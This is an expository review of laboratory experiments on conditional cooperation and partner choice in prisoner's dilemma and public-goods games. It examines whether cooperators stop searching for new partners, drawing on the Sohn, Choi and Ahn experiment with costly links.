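# Conditional cooperation and partner choice in experiments: do cooperators stop searching for new partners?

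## The games, the choice of partners and what counts as searching

The prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game are among the games researchers use most often to study cooperation in the laboratory. In both, a player can give up money so that others gain more than the player loses, but would earn more in any single round by keeping it. Many people give anyway, and a good number of them are conditional cooperators, who cooperate more when others cooperate more or when they expect others to. Cooperation tends to decay over repeated rounds when players cannot choose whom they play with, and it usually holds up better when they can choose, refuse or drop partners.

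It is less clear what cooperators do once they have good partners. Sohn, Choi and Ahn (2011), in *Core-periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks*, concluded from one such experiment that cooperators stopped searching for new partners once they had enough cooperative ones. That sounds plausible, but it is hard to check because a record of who played with whom doesn't show whether a player stopped searching or never needed to search. For example, a player who has kept the same five good partners for ten rounds and approached nobody else may have searched, found five and decided that was enough, or she may have started the game next to five cooperators.

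### The two games

In a prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. The usual letters for the payoffs, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, are $R$ (the reward each player gets if both cooperate), $P$ (the punishment each gets if both defect), $T$ (the temptation payoff of a lone defector) and $S$ (the sucker's payoff of a lone cooperator). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

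$$T > R > P > S.$$

In the game used by Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, a player whose partner cooperates earns 7 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player earns 1 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the partner does, but two players who both defect earn 1 each instead of the 4 each they would earn by both cooperating.

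The linear public-goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Each of $n$ players gets an endowment of $E$ tokens and puts some number $g_i$ of them into a common project. Every token in the project pays $m$ to every member of the group, including those who put in nothing. Player $i$ earns

$$\pi_i = E - g_i + m\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j, \qquad \tfrac{1}{n} < m < 1.$$

With four players, 20 tokens each and $m = 0.4$, a token put into the project returns 0.4 to the person who contributed it and 1.6 to the group as a whole. Each player earns 32 if everybody contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. A free rider, someone who contributes nothing whatever the others do, earns 44 in a group with three full contributors, who earn 24 each.

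Some experiments combine the two games by placing players in a network, where each plays only with the people they are linked to. *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions* (Zhu, 2026) reanalysed an online experiment of this kind. A cooperator gave up 50 units for each neighbour, and each neighbour received 100. Each link is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 100, 50, 0 and −50, except that a player makes a single choice for all neighbours.

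If people play either game only once and care only about their own earnings, theory predicts defection, because defecting (or contributing nothing) earns more whatever the others do. When the game is repeated, a partner can respond to earlier choices. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, write that against someone who reciprocates, it can be in a player's self-interest to cooperate now in order to receive cooperation later. In theory, a known last round removes this incentive. A selfish player defects in the last round, so cooperating in the round before cannot bring later cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Hauk and Nagel (2000), in *Choice of Partners in Multiple Two-Person Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, accordingly give defection in every period as the only Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated game (a Nash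 equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone).

Real players do not reason that far back. Wang and colleagues note that in finitely repeated games without partner choice, cooperation typically starts at 50–60% and falls to around 10% in the final few rounds. The collapse in the last rounds, when players know or guess that the game is about to end, is called the end-game effect. Partner choice does not eliminate it.

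The option to leave a partner complicates the theory again. A defector can now cheat and walk away before any retaliation, and for that reason, as Graser and colleagues explain, there is no equilibrium in which everyone cooperates from the first round of every new partnership. But cooperators can walk away too. In their evolutionary simulations that second force won: average cooperation was 42% higher with the option to leave than without it. (They warn against reading much into the exact figure, which depends on the range of payoffs they averaged over.)

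### How experimenters let players choose

"Partner choice" covers any rule that lets players influence whom they play with, and what an observer can learn about search depends on which rule is used.

Asking how many partners are enough makes sense only where players can add a partner without dropping one. In the model of Graser and colleagues, a player has one partner at a time and can look for a new one only by giving up the old. Hauk and Nagel instead put students in groups of seven, where each student played six games at once, one with each of the other members, and made a separate decision in each. Wang and colleagues put 24 people in a group, gave each of them five partners to begin with, and let the number grow.

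Experiments also differ in whose consent a match requires. Hauk and Nagel compared a lock-in rule, under which every pair had to play, with a unilateral rule, under which a pair played if either member wanted to, and a mutual rule, under which both had to agree. No game took place in 36% of cases under the unilateral rule and in 54% under the mutual one. The unilateral rule also made it possible to observe how people behave in games they had tried to avoid, which is rare. Players who had opted out but had to play anyway defected 81% of the time, compared with 24% for players who had opted in. Staying out paid zero and mutual defection paid −1, so anyone who expected a partner to defect had good reason to opt out. A player who avoids new matches is therefore not necessarily a contented cooperator.

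In many network experiments, forming a link takes the consent of both players, but either can cut it alone. Wang and colleagues used these rules, and a rejected proposal used up the proposer's move, which gave players a reason to approach only those likely to accept. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, instead let one randomly selected member of an unlinked pair form the link alone. When links need mutual consent, an unpopular player may search throughout the game without forming one, so search has to be measured by proposals and acceptances.

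Whether a player gains from adding a partner depends partly on what a link costs and what having no link pays. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma only the order of the payoffs matters, but once players can go without a partner, each payoff must also be compared with the payoff from having no link, as Wang and colleagues point out. Their links were free, and even mutual defection paid 1, against zero for no link, so a player who wanted to earn more would prefer a link to a fellow defector over no link, and would always gain from one more cooperator. *Cooperation and punishment mechanisms in uncertain and dynamic networks* (2022), an experiment with groups of 12, also paid players nothing from people to whom they had no link. Sohn and colleagues, however, charged players an amount that rose ever more steeply with the number of links, so beyond some point even another cooperative partner would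 lose them money. A player who stops there may be satisfied with their current partners, or may just be avoiding that loss.

Experiments also differ in who picks the candidates. Wang and colleagues let players approach anyone they liked. In the data that Zhu used, a computer drew 30% of all possible pairs after each round. If the two players already had a link, either could break it; if not, they could form one if both agreed. Shirado and Christakis drew only 5% of pairs, about six per round. In *Know Thy Neighbor* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2014), players could ask for a new partner, but the computer chose which one. In each period, they could ask for a new partner, break a link or do nothing, but could not do both of the first two. A player who broke a link with a defector therefore could not ask for a replacement until the next period, and would look like a player with no interest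 in new partners.

When players choose partners freely, experimenters can see who takes the initiative, but it is hard to say why a player makes no proposal. Random offers show only whether a player would accept a partner who turned up. However, the experimenter controls how often these offers arise, so a low number of acceptances cannot be due to players lacking the energy to look.

Finally, studies differ in how much players know about strangers. Wang and colleagues showed players everyone's moves from up to five previous rounds. Zhu's participants saw what the other person had just done. Antonioni and colleagues provided that information for free in one treatment and charged for it in two others, always less than the gain from playing with a cooperator. In Graser and colleagues' model, players know nothing about a new partner's past. The less players know about strangers, the riskier it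 is to switch partners, and the harder it is to tell whether those who stay are satisfied or just cautious.

### Staying, leaving and searching

Staying means keeping a current link, leaving means ending one, and searching means proposing a link to, or accepting one from, a player with whom one has no current link. A player can stay with every partner and still search for more, or leave three defectors in a row without searching for replacements.

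Studies often don't separate searching for a new partner from leaving or staying with a current one, sometimes because the rules of the game make that impossible. Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, let participants break links after each interaction and found that they broke them mainly with defectors, which is a finding about leaving. In a public-goods experiment, *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, participants changed their partner preference when the partner had contributed relatively less than they had, which combines leaving and searching in one act. In the game that Sohn and colleagues ran, a link lapsed unless both players proposed to each other again in the next round, so most of a well-connected player's proposals served to keep existing partners.

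The average number of links, which many papers plot, also does not separate searching, leaving and accepting. In the free-information treatment of Antonioni and colleagues, it fell from four to just under three in the first three periods and then rose to about six. The rise could come from more searching, less leaving, or strangers becoming more willing to accept proposals as cooperation spread. Wang and colleagues are more helpful because they report proposals, acceptances and deletions separately and break them down by whether each party was cooperating.

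### What would show that search narrows

A cooperative link is one in which both players cooperate. Search narrows if a player searches less as their number of cooperative links rises. This definition covers behaviour, whatever the motive. A player might search less because links are costly, because strangers are risky, or because they already have enough partners.

Direct evidence would have to count proposals to new partners separately from proposals that renew existing links. Suppose a player sends eight proposals in round 5, three of them to current partners, and eight in round 15, seven of them to current partners. Her total is unchanged, but her search has fallen from five proposals to one. Total proposals can also fall when search does not, for example when a player loses several partners and does not propose to them again.

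The comparison also has to be made within the same round, between players who have few cooperative links and players who have many. Cooperative links accumulate over time, and so do other things that might reduce search. Players get tired or settle into habits, and near a known end, a new link has few rounds left in which its benefits could outweigh the risk of trying it. If search falls from round 5 to round 19 while cooperative links rise, the fall may have nothing to do with the links.

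Even that comparison misleads unless the pool, meaning the players still available as new partners, is equally good for both. Suppose a group of 24 has 12 cooperators, and two of them have links only with other cooperators. One has two links, so nine of the 21 strangers left to her are cooperators. The other has nine links, and only two of his 14 strangers are. If both are equally keen on cooperators and equally wary of everyone else, he will search less than she does because he has fewer good partners left to find. This problem grows over time. In the model of Graser and colleagues, the pool is not a random draw from the population, because it also contains people who have just left a partner or been left by one. The pool can also become empty. In some of the games that Wang and colleagues ran, nearly everyone had a link to everyone else by round 4, and players who have nobody left to propose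 to will show no search, whatever their preferences.

Comparing one player with another can also mislead. People with many cooperative links in round 10 probably got some of them by searching a lot in rounds 1 to 9. If eager searchers stay eager, they will search more than others even as each of them slows down, and the comparison will hide the slowdown. Following the same player over time avoids this problem, but then the round is no longer fixed. Ideally a study would do both, or assign the starting links at random.

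The data that Zhu analysed come fairly close to this standard. They record acceptance of a new partner separately from keeping or cutting an old one, and the opportunities come from random draws. The statistical models of acceptance distinguish cooperating from defecting candidates and control for the round, the number of neighbours, and how many of them cooperated. However, Zhu built the models to study decision time, and the overall acceptance rates are not conclusive. Cooperators accepted 9,931 of 10,998 offers of a link to another cooperator, or 90%. That average could still hide narrowing if players with no cooperative neighbours accepted nearly every offer and players with ten accepted noticeably fewer. It also measures only half of search, since players in that experiment could accept new partners but not seek them out.

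## How conditional cooperation is measured and how common it is

A player who puts 5 of her 20 tokens into the project in a public-goods game may be matching what she expects the others to give, or she may give 5 whatever they do. Her contribution alone doesn't show which. In a stingier group, she would give less in the first case but still give 5 in the second. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, designed an experiment that distinguishes these motives, and researchers have reused it with small changes ever since.

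### The strategy method

The 44 participants were students at the University of Zurich, none of them studying economics. They played the four-player game described earlier, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token. Before starting, they all correctly answered ten control questions about the payoffs.

Each student then made two decisions without knowing what the others had decided. The first was a single contribution from 0 to 20. For the second, the student filled in a table with 21 rows, stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution of the other three members, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 20. Economists call this method, in which participants state in advance what they would do in every possible situation, the strategy method.

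The table had to affect earnings, because otherwise students could fill it in generously at no cost. After everyone had finished, one participant threw a four-sided die to select one member of each group. The table determined that member's contribution, while the other three gave their ordinary contributions. Suppose those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth member had written 5 in the row for 6. She then gave 5 tokens, the project held 23, and each member received 9.2 from it. Because any row could end up costing money, a student who wanted only to earn as much as possible should have written 0 in all 21.

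The students knew they were playing a single anonymous round, so a concern for reputation cannot explain why a student would enter higher contributions in the table when others contribute more.

Half of the students (22 of 44) gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen (30%) wrote 0 in every row, though the paper's abstract gives the share as a third. Six showed a hump-shaped pattern, roughly matching the others up to about 10 tokens and giving less and less beyond that. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

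Most of the conditional cooperators did not fully match the others' contributions. Only four students wrote exactly the others' average in every row, and only 11.9% of all the conditional cooperators' entries were higher than the average they responded to. Fischbacher and colleagues call this a self-serving bias, and it may be enough to explain why cooperation decays.

### How many people are conditional cooperators

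The original sample of 44 students was small, but the main result has held up. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, repeated the experiment with 140 students in Zurich and found 55% conditional cooperators, 23% free riders, 12% with hump-shaped contribution tables and 10% who fitted no category. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation: review and refinement*, pooled contribution tables from more than 7,000 participants in 17 replications. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave a fixed positive amount whatever the others did. The shares of the other types vary more from place to place. According to FORRT's catalogue of replications, Herrmann and Thöni (2009) found about as many conditional cooperators in Russia as in Switzerland, but a different mix of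 the other types.

The percentage of conditional cooperators depends on who takes part and on how researchers define the type. Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation: Type stability across games*, applied Thöni and Volk's definitions to 232 American online workers and classified 79% as conditional cooperators and 14% as free riders. Those definitions, like the original ones, depend on whether the contributions in a person's table rise, and hardly at all on how steeply. A person who writes 0 in the first eleven rows and 1 in the last ten qualifies as a conditional cooperator, although she never gives more than one token.

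Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, describe their earlier analysis of 551 participants, who filled in 397 different tables. They grouped the tables by similarity and found that 38.8% of participants were strong conditional cooperators, who matched the others' contributions one for one or almost. Weak conditional cooperators gave roughly half of what the others gave. In their new experiment, only about a quarter of participants were strong conditional cooperators. It is therefore fair to say that half of people are conditional cooperators if that means giving more when others give more, but a smaller share come close to matching what others give.

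### Why contributions fall in fixed groups

In a hypothetical fixed group of four, each player gives 10 tokens in the first round and then 80% of what the other three averaged in the round before. Each player's contribution falls to 8, 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1 tokens over the next four rounds, and to 1.3 by round ten. Nobody in this group is a free rider, yet each person's earnings drop from 26 tokens in the first round to under 21 in the tenth.

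One free rider among people who match perfectly has a similar effect. If three members always give exactly what their groupmates averaged in the previous round and the fourth always gives nothing, the three matchers' contributions fall from 10 to 6.7, then 4.4, 3.0 and 2.0. Because the group is fixed, each matcher can respond to the free rider only by giving less, which leads the other two matchers to give less in turn. If the three could exclude him, they would keep giving 10.

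Fischbacher and Gächter tried to find out which of these does more damage in practice by having the same 140 students fill in the table and also play ten ordinary rounds. Some filled in the table first, and others played the rounds first. The computer reshuffled the groups every round, which removed most of the incentive to build a reputation. In each round the students also stated how much they expected the others to give, and earned a little extra for accurate guesses. Contributions started at around 8 tokens and fell by about 0.6 tokens a round, in all six sessions.

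The students' expectations followed a simple rule. If $b_t$ is what a player expects the others to give on average in round $t$, and $\bar g_{t-1}$ is what they gave on average in the previous round, then

$$b_t = 0.118 + 0.415\,\bar g_{t-1} + 0.569\,b_{t-1}.$$

A player who expected 10 tokens and saw 6 would expect about 8.3 next time. The weights on the earlier expectation and the observed contribution add up to almost exactly 1, so expectations would barely move if people gave what they expected from others. Contributions therefore did not fall simply because people grew more pessimistic with time.

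The researchers then ran simulations, in which perfect matchers who formed expectations by this rule kept contributing at a stable level. When the simulated players instead used the students' actual tables and their estimated way of combining them with expectations, contributions fell about as fast as they had in the laboratory. The decline changed little when every simulated player had the same average table, which removed free riders as a separate type. In that table, a player gives about 1 token plus 0.425 for every token the others give, so the response to 8 tokens is about 4.4. Free riders pull that average down, but cooperation can decay in a group without them.

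### Neighbours who cannot be dropped

If people respond to those around them, cooperators might do better when their neighbours are also neighbours of each other, because they could reinforce one another's cooperation. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, tested this with groups of 24 online workers who played ten rounds. Each player had five fixed neighbours, shared a public good with them and saw what each had contributed in the previous round. Only the wider network varied, from four separate, fully connected groups of six to a random network in which a player's neighbours were rarely connected to each other.

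The network's shape made no significant difference to contributions in any round. There were three to eight games per network, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. But the contribution curves looked alike, and most of the gaps between them were already there in the first round, before the network could affect them.

Suri and Watts then tested whether their players were conditional cooperators. In 30 further games, a computer secretly played four of the 24 positions and gave either everything or nothing in every round. Nearly every human player had exactly one of these four as a neighbour. People gave more when the computer players gave everything and less when they gave nothing, so they did respond to their neighbours. In tightly connected groups, neighbours' contributions became more alike, but they settled at a low level as readily as at a high one. Connecting people who react to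 each other helps only if they start out cooperating, and nothing in these games grouped cooperators together.

In a last series, the researchers placed the generous computer players in pairs, so that some people had two of them as neighbours. These people gave more than people with none but less than people with one. The one-neighbour figure comes from the earlier series, but a check found no general fall in contributions over the months in between. Suri and Watts suggest that too many unconditional cooperators tempt people to free ride, which fits the hump-shaped tables from Zurich. People two steps away from the computer players gave no more than usual.

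### Are conditional cooperators confused?

All of this assumes that participants understand the game. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) tested this assumption by having people knowingly play with computers. A computer gains nothing from a contribution, so people who match others out of fairness should have stopped matching. But participants divided into the same types as in games with humans. People's behaviour with computers correlated with their behaviour with humans, and those who misunderstood how to maximise their income cooperated more. The standard control questions did not guarantee that participants understood the game.

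A confused person could produce a rising table, because they may take the 21 rows as a hint that their answers ought to differ. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* came close to testing this directly in an experiment with 191 students in Prague. In one condition, the computer generated the groupmates' contributions, and the students conditioned their own on the average of three random numbers unrelated to those contributions. The groupmates were real people who received the payoffs, so the students didn't have to wonder who got the computer's earnings. Contributions in the tables still rose by 0.32 tokens for each extra token in the meaningless average, compared with 0.49 in the usual version, and 41% of the students counted as conditional cooperators, compared with 58%.

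By that measure, about two thirds of the usual pattern was unrelated to other people's behaviour. The share was 59% when the experimenters gave the two versions to different students, and 45% among students who understood the instructions well. That is a lot of noise in a method researchers use to measure fairness, though over half of the pattern remained among those who understood.

Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies maximise their own income and which maximise the group's. They found no significant change in the contribution tables or in contributions over repeated rounds. If confusion drove the results, the information should have changed them, at least for participants who understood it.

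Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, repeated the comparison between human and computer groupmates, but required participants to answer the quiz correctly before starting. This time people contributed more with humans than with computers, and the mix of types differed significantly between the two conditions. The researchers attribute what people still contributed with computers mainly to social norms, and conclude that choices in these games do reveal motives.

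Two letters in the same journal disputed this. Wang, Li and colleagues had measured confusion by asking for the best contribution when the others had given a stated amount, and only 2.5% to 4% of participants got it wrong. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, report that 74% of participants in one of the two studies failed a different question, taken from Burton-Chellew and colleagues, which asked whether the contribution that maximises a player's earnings in a round depends on what the others contribute. The correct answer is no, because that contribution is always 0. Some participants may have believed that their choice could influence the others within the same round. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that the study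 had no comparison group with fewer control questions, so it cannot show that better instructions removed the confusion. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Reply to Strømland et al.*, answered that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

Better evidence against confusion, at least for some people, comes from the experiment by Fallucchi and colleagues. Besides the usual game, they used three in which a player does not earn the most by giving nothing. In one of these, a player earns the most by contributing 7 tokens, whatever the others do, and giving less than 7 makes everyone worse off. Someone who matches out of confusion or habit would give 3 tokens when the others average 3, and so hurt the whole group. Most strong conditional cooperators instead gave the amount that earned them the most whenever matching would have hurt everybody, and matched one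 for one only when matching benefited the group. That would be hard to do without understanding the payoffs.

These findings are consistent with each other if confusion is concentrated among the people whose tables rise only a little. Eichenseer and Moser found some support for this when their online workers also played a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's choice before choosing. Almost 80% of the strong conditional cooperators cooperated if and only if the first player had cooperated, but only 50% of the weak ones did. A two-player game with two options is much harder to misunderstand than a table with 21 rows, and 58% of all participants still cooperated conditionally in that game. So confusion probably inflates the share of conditional cooperators in public-goods games but doesn't account for all of it.

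Initial confusion could also explain why cooperation declines, since contributions may fall as players gradually learn that keeping their tokens earns them more. Burton-Chellew and West's *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* compared this explanation with the fairness-based one across 237 published games and found that learning from payoffs explained the decline better. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, contributions fell most steeply when players saw their own payoffs, whether or not they could also see what their groupmates gave.

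Learning cannot be the only explanation, however. Fischbacher and Gächter cite a 1988 experiment by Andreoni in which cooperation recovered when the game restarted, although players who had learned to free ride should have kept doing so. In their own data, students who filled in the table after ten rounds of play gave much the same answers as students who had not played yet, so the experience had not taught them to write zeros.

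### Do people keep their type?

Researchers who speak of "types" imply that people who cooperate conditionally will keep doing so over time and in different games. Types do seem roughly stable over time. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) review earlier studies in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*. In one, researchers measured the same people three times over five months, and half of them showed the same pattern each time. In another, with two versions of a public-goods game played four months apart, 66% and 59% kept their type. But in two experiments with the sequential prisoner's dilemma, conditional cooperation became less common with repetition.

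How consistently people are classified across games depends on their type. Of the people whom Eichenseer and Moser classified as conditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, 93% were also conditional cooperators in the public-goods game. This is weaker evidence of stability than it may seem, because 79% of all participants were conditional cooperators in the public-goods game. Of those classified as selfish in the prisoner's dilemma, 56% were conditional cooperators in the public-goods game and only 35% were free riders.

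Baader and colleagues (2026) varied the payoffs instead. Their participants, 138 online workers and 152 students in Nottingham, played eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas without learning any results in between. Mutual cooperation always paid each player 500, but the reward for defecting on a cooperator was either 600 or 800, and the payoff of a lone cooperator also varied. The share of conditional cooperators ranged from 27% to 48% across the games, and more than 70% of participants changed their strategy at least once. They were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would gain them little and when it would cost the other player a lot.

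Such switching could be carelessness, so a second study had each participant make choices in 64 games, enough to estimate how much weight each person gave to the other player's earnings and how erratically they chose. Twelve percent of second movers always responded to cooperation by taking the higher payoff, and 6% always cooperated in return. Most of the others varied their response with the payoffs, and 66% of all second movers gave significantly positive weight to the other player's earnings.

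Most people, then, stop returning cooperation when the gain from defecting is large enough, so percentages from one experiment may not apply to another. In Wang, Suri and Watts's partner-choice experiment, defecting on a cooperator earned 7 instead of 4, a gain of 75%. The largest gain in the games of Baader and colleagues was 60%, so their results suggest that fewer than half of the players in the partner-choice game might return cooperation in a single round. None of these measurements involved choosing partners, so they don't show whether a person's type predicts how that person searches for partners.

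### A preference or a strategy

Researchers use "conditional cooperation" in two senses and don't always distinguish them. In the Zurich experiments it means a preference for giving more if others give more, even in a single round with nothing to gain later. In repeated games it often means reciprocity, a pattern in which players cooperate after their partners cooperate and defect after their partners defect. Suri and Watts observed reciprocity among players who faced the same neighbours for ten rounds, so some may have returned their neighbours' generosity to encourage more of it.

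Suppose a player who cares only about her own money plays ten rounds of Wang, Suri and Watts's game with a partner who cooperates in the first round and then copies her previous move. If she always defects, she earns 7 once and 1 nine times, for a total of 16. If she cooperates for nine rounds, earning 4 in each, and defects in the last, she earns 43. Until the last round, nobody could tell her apart from someone who likes to return cooperation.

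The students in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment gave more over the ten rounds than their own contribution tables predicted, especially in the first five. The researchers suggest that some were investing in cooperation to raise what others would expect and give, which may happen even among near-strangers. In the last five rounds, the students' contributions moved closer to the tables.

Players who can choose their partners have even more reason to cooperate for profit, because cooperators attract partners and defectors lose them. Someone who returns every partner's cooperation in such an experiment might still have entered only zeros if asked to fill in a contribution table. The final round is the best place to tell whether players prefer to return cooperation or cooperate for profit. Players with the preference would still cooperate with a partner they expect to cooperate, whereas those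 cooperating for profit would have nothing left to gain.

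## The case that cooperators stop searching once they have enough cooperative partners

In a fixed group, a player can respond to a free rider only by giving less. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Sohn and colleagues, players could also approach anyone they liked and drop any partner who disappointed them. The researchers ran four sessions of 20 rounds in Seoul in 2010, with 35 to 40 people in each and 150 in all. Cooperators did well, and the researchers attributed this partly to cooperators having stopped searching for new partners, which kept defectors out.

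### What a partner cost and what a partner paid

Each round had two stages. First, players could each propose to up to 20 others, and two people played together only if each had proposed to the other. Then each player chose, separately for each partner, whether to cooperate or defect. Links lapsed unless both players renewed them, so a player who made no proposals lost all her partners.

Two players who both cooperated earned 75 points each, and two who both defected earned 25 each. A cooperator whose partner defected earned nothing. *QUIT-for-TAT and the Endogenous Structure of Cooperation in Voluntary Dilemmas* (Scholz and Ahn, 2011) describes a sister experiment with the same three payoffs, where the defector in a mixed pair earned 100.

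Links cost points. A player with $k$ links paid

$$a(k-1)^2,$$

where $a$ was 4.4 in two of the sessions and 8.8 in the other two. The first link was free, and the $k$-th link added $a(k-1)^2 - a(k-2)^2 = a(2k-3)$ to the bill. In the low-cost sessions the second link therefore cost 4.4 points, the sixth 39.6 and the tenth 74.8. A cooperative link brought in 75, so the tenth was just worth having and the eleventh, at 83.6, was not. In the high-cost sessions the fifth link cost 61.6 and the sixth 79.2, so five was the best number. If every partner cooperates, a cooperator's net earnings in one round are as follows.

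| Cooperative links | Low-cost sessions | High-cost sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 260 | 221 |
| 5 | 305 | 234 |
| 6 | 340 | 230 |
| 7 | 367 | 208 |
| 8 | 384 | 169 |
| 9 | 393 | 112 |
| 10 | 394 | 37 |
| 11 | 385 | −55 |

The payoffs in the low-cost column level off as links are added. Six links yield 340 of a possible 394 points, and the tenth link adds only a fifth of a point. Sohn and colleagues report that players seldom had ten links, and they think the small gain from links beyond the sixth explains this. A cooperator who looked for more partners also risked meeting defectors.

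The best number of links also depends on what a player expects of her partners. For a cooperator who thinks that only half of her partners will cooperate, Sohn and colleagues put the average payoff at 50 points per link, which makes seven links best in the low-cost sessions and four in the high-cost ones. But if half of her partners bring her 75 points and the other half nothing, the average is 37.5, and the best numbers are five and three. A cooperator who distrusts strangers this much has reason to aim for about half the number of partners given in the table.

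Having too many partners could lead to large losses. In a high-cost session, a player with 12 partners would have lost 165 points in a round even if all 12 cooperated. Three participants, all in high-cost sessions, finished the game with a negative total, and one was 4,727 points down. No game paid less than zero, so link costs must account for these losses. Cooperators therefore had a reason to limit their proposals, since they could expect most of their old partners to renew, which left less room for new ones, and any stranger who accepted would add to their costs. Defectors lacked this reason because they could expect most of their proposals to fail.

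### Quit-for-Tat and roving

Cooperation rose in all four sessions. In the low-cost sessions it went from 50% and 45% of choices in the first round to 73% and 75% in the seventeenth. In the high-cost sessions it went from 53% and 67% to 83% and 79%. Cooperation then fell to between 11% and 26% in the last round.

Sohn and colleagues suggest that players in the high-cost sessions cooperated more because five good partners seem easier to find than ten, so players were more willing to start by cooperating. That would fit the idea that players have a target number of partners in mind. But there were only two sessions at each cost level, and the two high-cost sessions differed by 14 percentage points in the first round, so chance could easily have produced the difference between cost levels.

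In an average round, 73% of players either cooperated with all their partners or defected on all of them. Sohn and colleagues base their analysis of strategies on these players, whom they call that round's cooperators and defectors. Across the four sessions, the number of cooperators grew from 48 in the first round to 80 in the sixteenth, and the number of defectors fell from 45 to 34.

The cooperators mostly kept partners who cooperated and dropped those who defected, a strategy the researchers call Quit-for-Tat. In every round, at least 95% of them proposed again to a partner who had cooperated, and until the last few rounds at least 93% then cooperated again. After the first round, cooperators proposed again to 27% of the partners who had defected on them in the low-cost sessions and to 8% in the high-cost sessions.

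As a result, cooperative links lasted longer than others. A pair who had both cooperated stayed together for the next round about 96% of the time, compared with 21% for a mixed pair and 14% for a pair of defectors. If 96% held throughout, two thirds of the cooperative links in round 5 would still exist in round 15. But a cooperator with six such links would lose one about every four rounds, so even a player who was satisfied with six partners would have to search a little to keep six.

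The defectors' strategy was roving, which means defecting on a partner, leaving, and looking for another to exploit. Averaged over the rounds, defectors proposed again to only 40% of the partners who had just cooperated in the low-cost sessions and 48% in the high-cost ones. This is puzzling because a partner who cooperates is the most profitable kind to have. Sohn and colleagues, who were also puzzled, suppose that defectors expected the exploited partner to drop them, or to defect if the link continued, and did not want to waste one of their 20 proposals.

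Defectors were even quicker to leave each other, and proposed again to only about a quarter of the partners who had also defected. They could have stayed together, since four links with other defectors would have earned each of them 60 points a round in a low-cost session. In Scholz and Ahn's experiment, half of all pairs of defectors did continue from one round to the next. In Seoul, most defectors preferred to try someone new every round, so they sent more proposals than cooperators did, but they ended up with fewer links.

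### A core that latecomers struggled to enter

By about round 15, the cooperators had formed a dense group in the middle of the network, with the defectors scattered loosely around it. Sohn and colleagues measured how central each player was by removing players in steps. They first removed everybody with no links, then everybody with at most one remaining link, then everybody with at most two, and so on, repeating each step until no such players remained. Players removed later were more central.

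Players with the same number of partners can score differently on this measure. If six cooperators all play with each other, each has five links, and all six remain until the limit reaches five. A defector may also have five links, but if his partners have no others, they all drop out when the limit reaches one, which leaves him with no links, so he drops out too. In the experiment, players who were deeper in the core cooperated more, earned more and kept more of their links. The association of depth with cooperation and earnings grew stronger until round 17.

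The researchers also checked whether there was one core or several separate cliques. They compared each round's network with 1,000 scrambled versions in which every player had the same number of links but different partners. The real networks split into groups less cleanly than the scrambled ones, whereas a network made of cliques would split more cleanly. This suggests a single core with a loose fringe.

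A dense core doesn't show that its members have stopped searching. In round 16 of one low-cost session, 17 of the 36 players cooperated with everyone. If each had found the ideal ten partners among the other 16, nearly two thirds of all possible links within the group would have existed. Any group of that size would look closed, even if its members had kept looking for partners until the end. Scholz and Ahn likewise regard the clustering of cooperators in their own experiment as a by-product of how people chose partners in a small group.

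Players who defected early on but later began to cooperate are more informative. They often could not join the core, whose members by then were evidently not proposing to them, or not often enough. We would expect this if cooperators had all the partners they wanted. However, cooperators who had met these players earlier may have remembered them as defectors, and those who had never met them couldn't be sure that they were not rovers. Scholz and Ahn report that reformed defectors in their experiment were increasingly likely to be exploited, sometimes by cooperators who already had a full set of partners, though a few did join the core.

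### The claim about search and the evidence for it

The claim about search comes from the supplementary material to the draft that Sohn and colleagues posted online before journal publication. They argue that roving defectors were bound to fail, partly because most cooperators dropped anyone who defected, but more importantly because cooperators stopped looking for new partners once they had enough cooperative links. Defectors therefore met either refusals or other defectors. The researchers do not say how many links are enough. They calculate that ten is the best number in the low-cost sessions, but they also say that cooperators seldom reached it, so they presumably mean something nearer six.

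Sohn and colleagues never made this claim one of their headline results. The abstract of their 2020 paper in the *Journal of Complex Networks* covers Quit-for-Tat, roving, the core and the cooperators' higher earnings, but not search. The draft's abstract did not mention search either, so its absence in 2020 doesn't mean that they had changed their minds. Sohn (2014), a short account of the experiment in *Strategic Foundation of Computational Social Science*, also omits the claim and concentrates on the core and its stable links.

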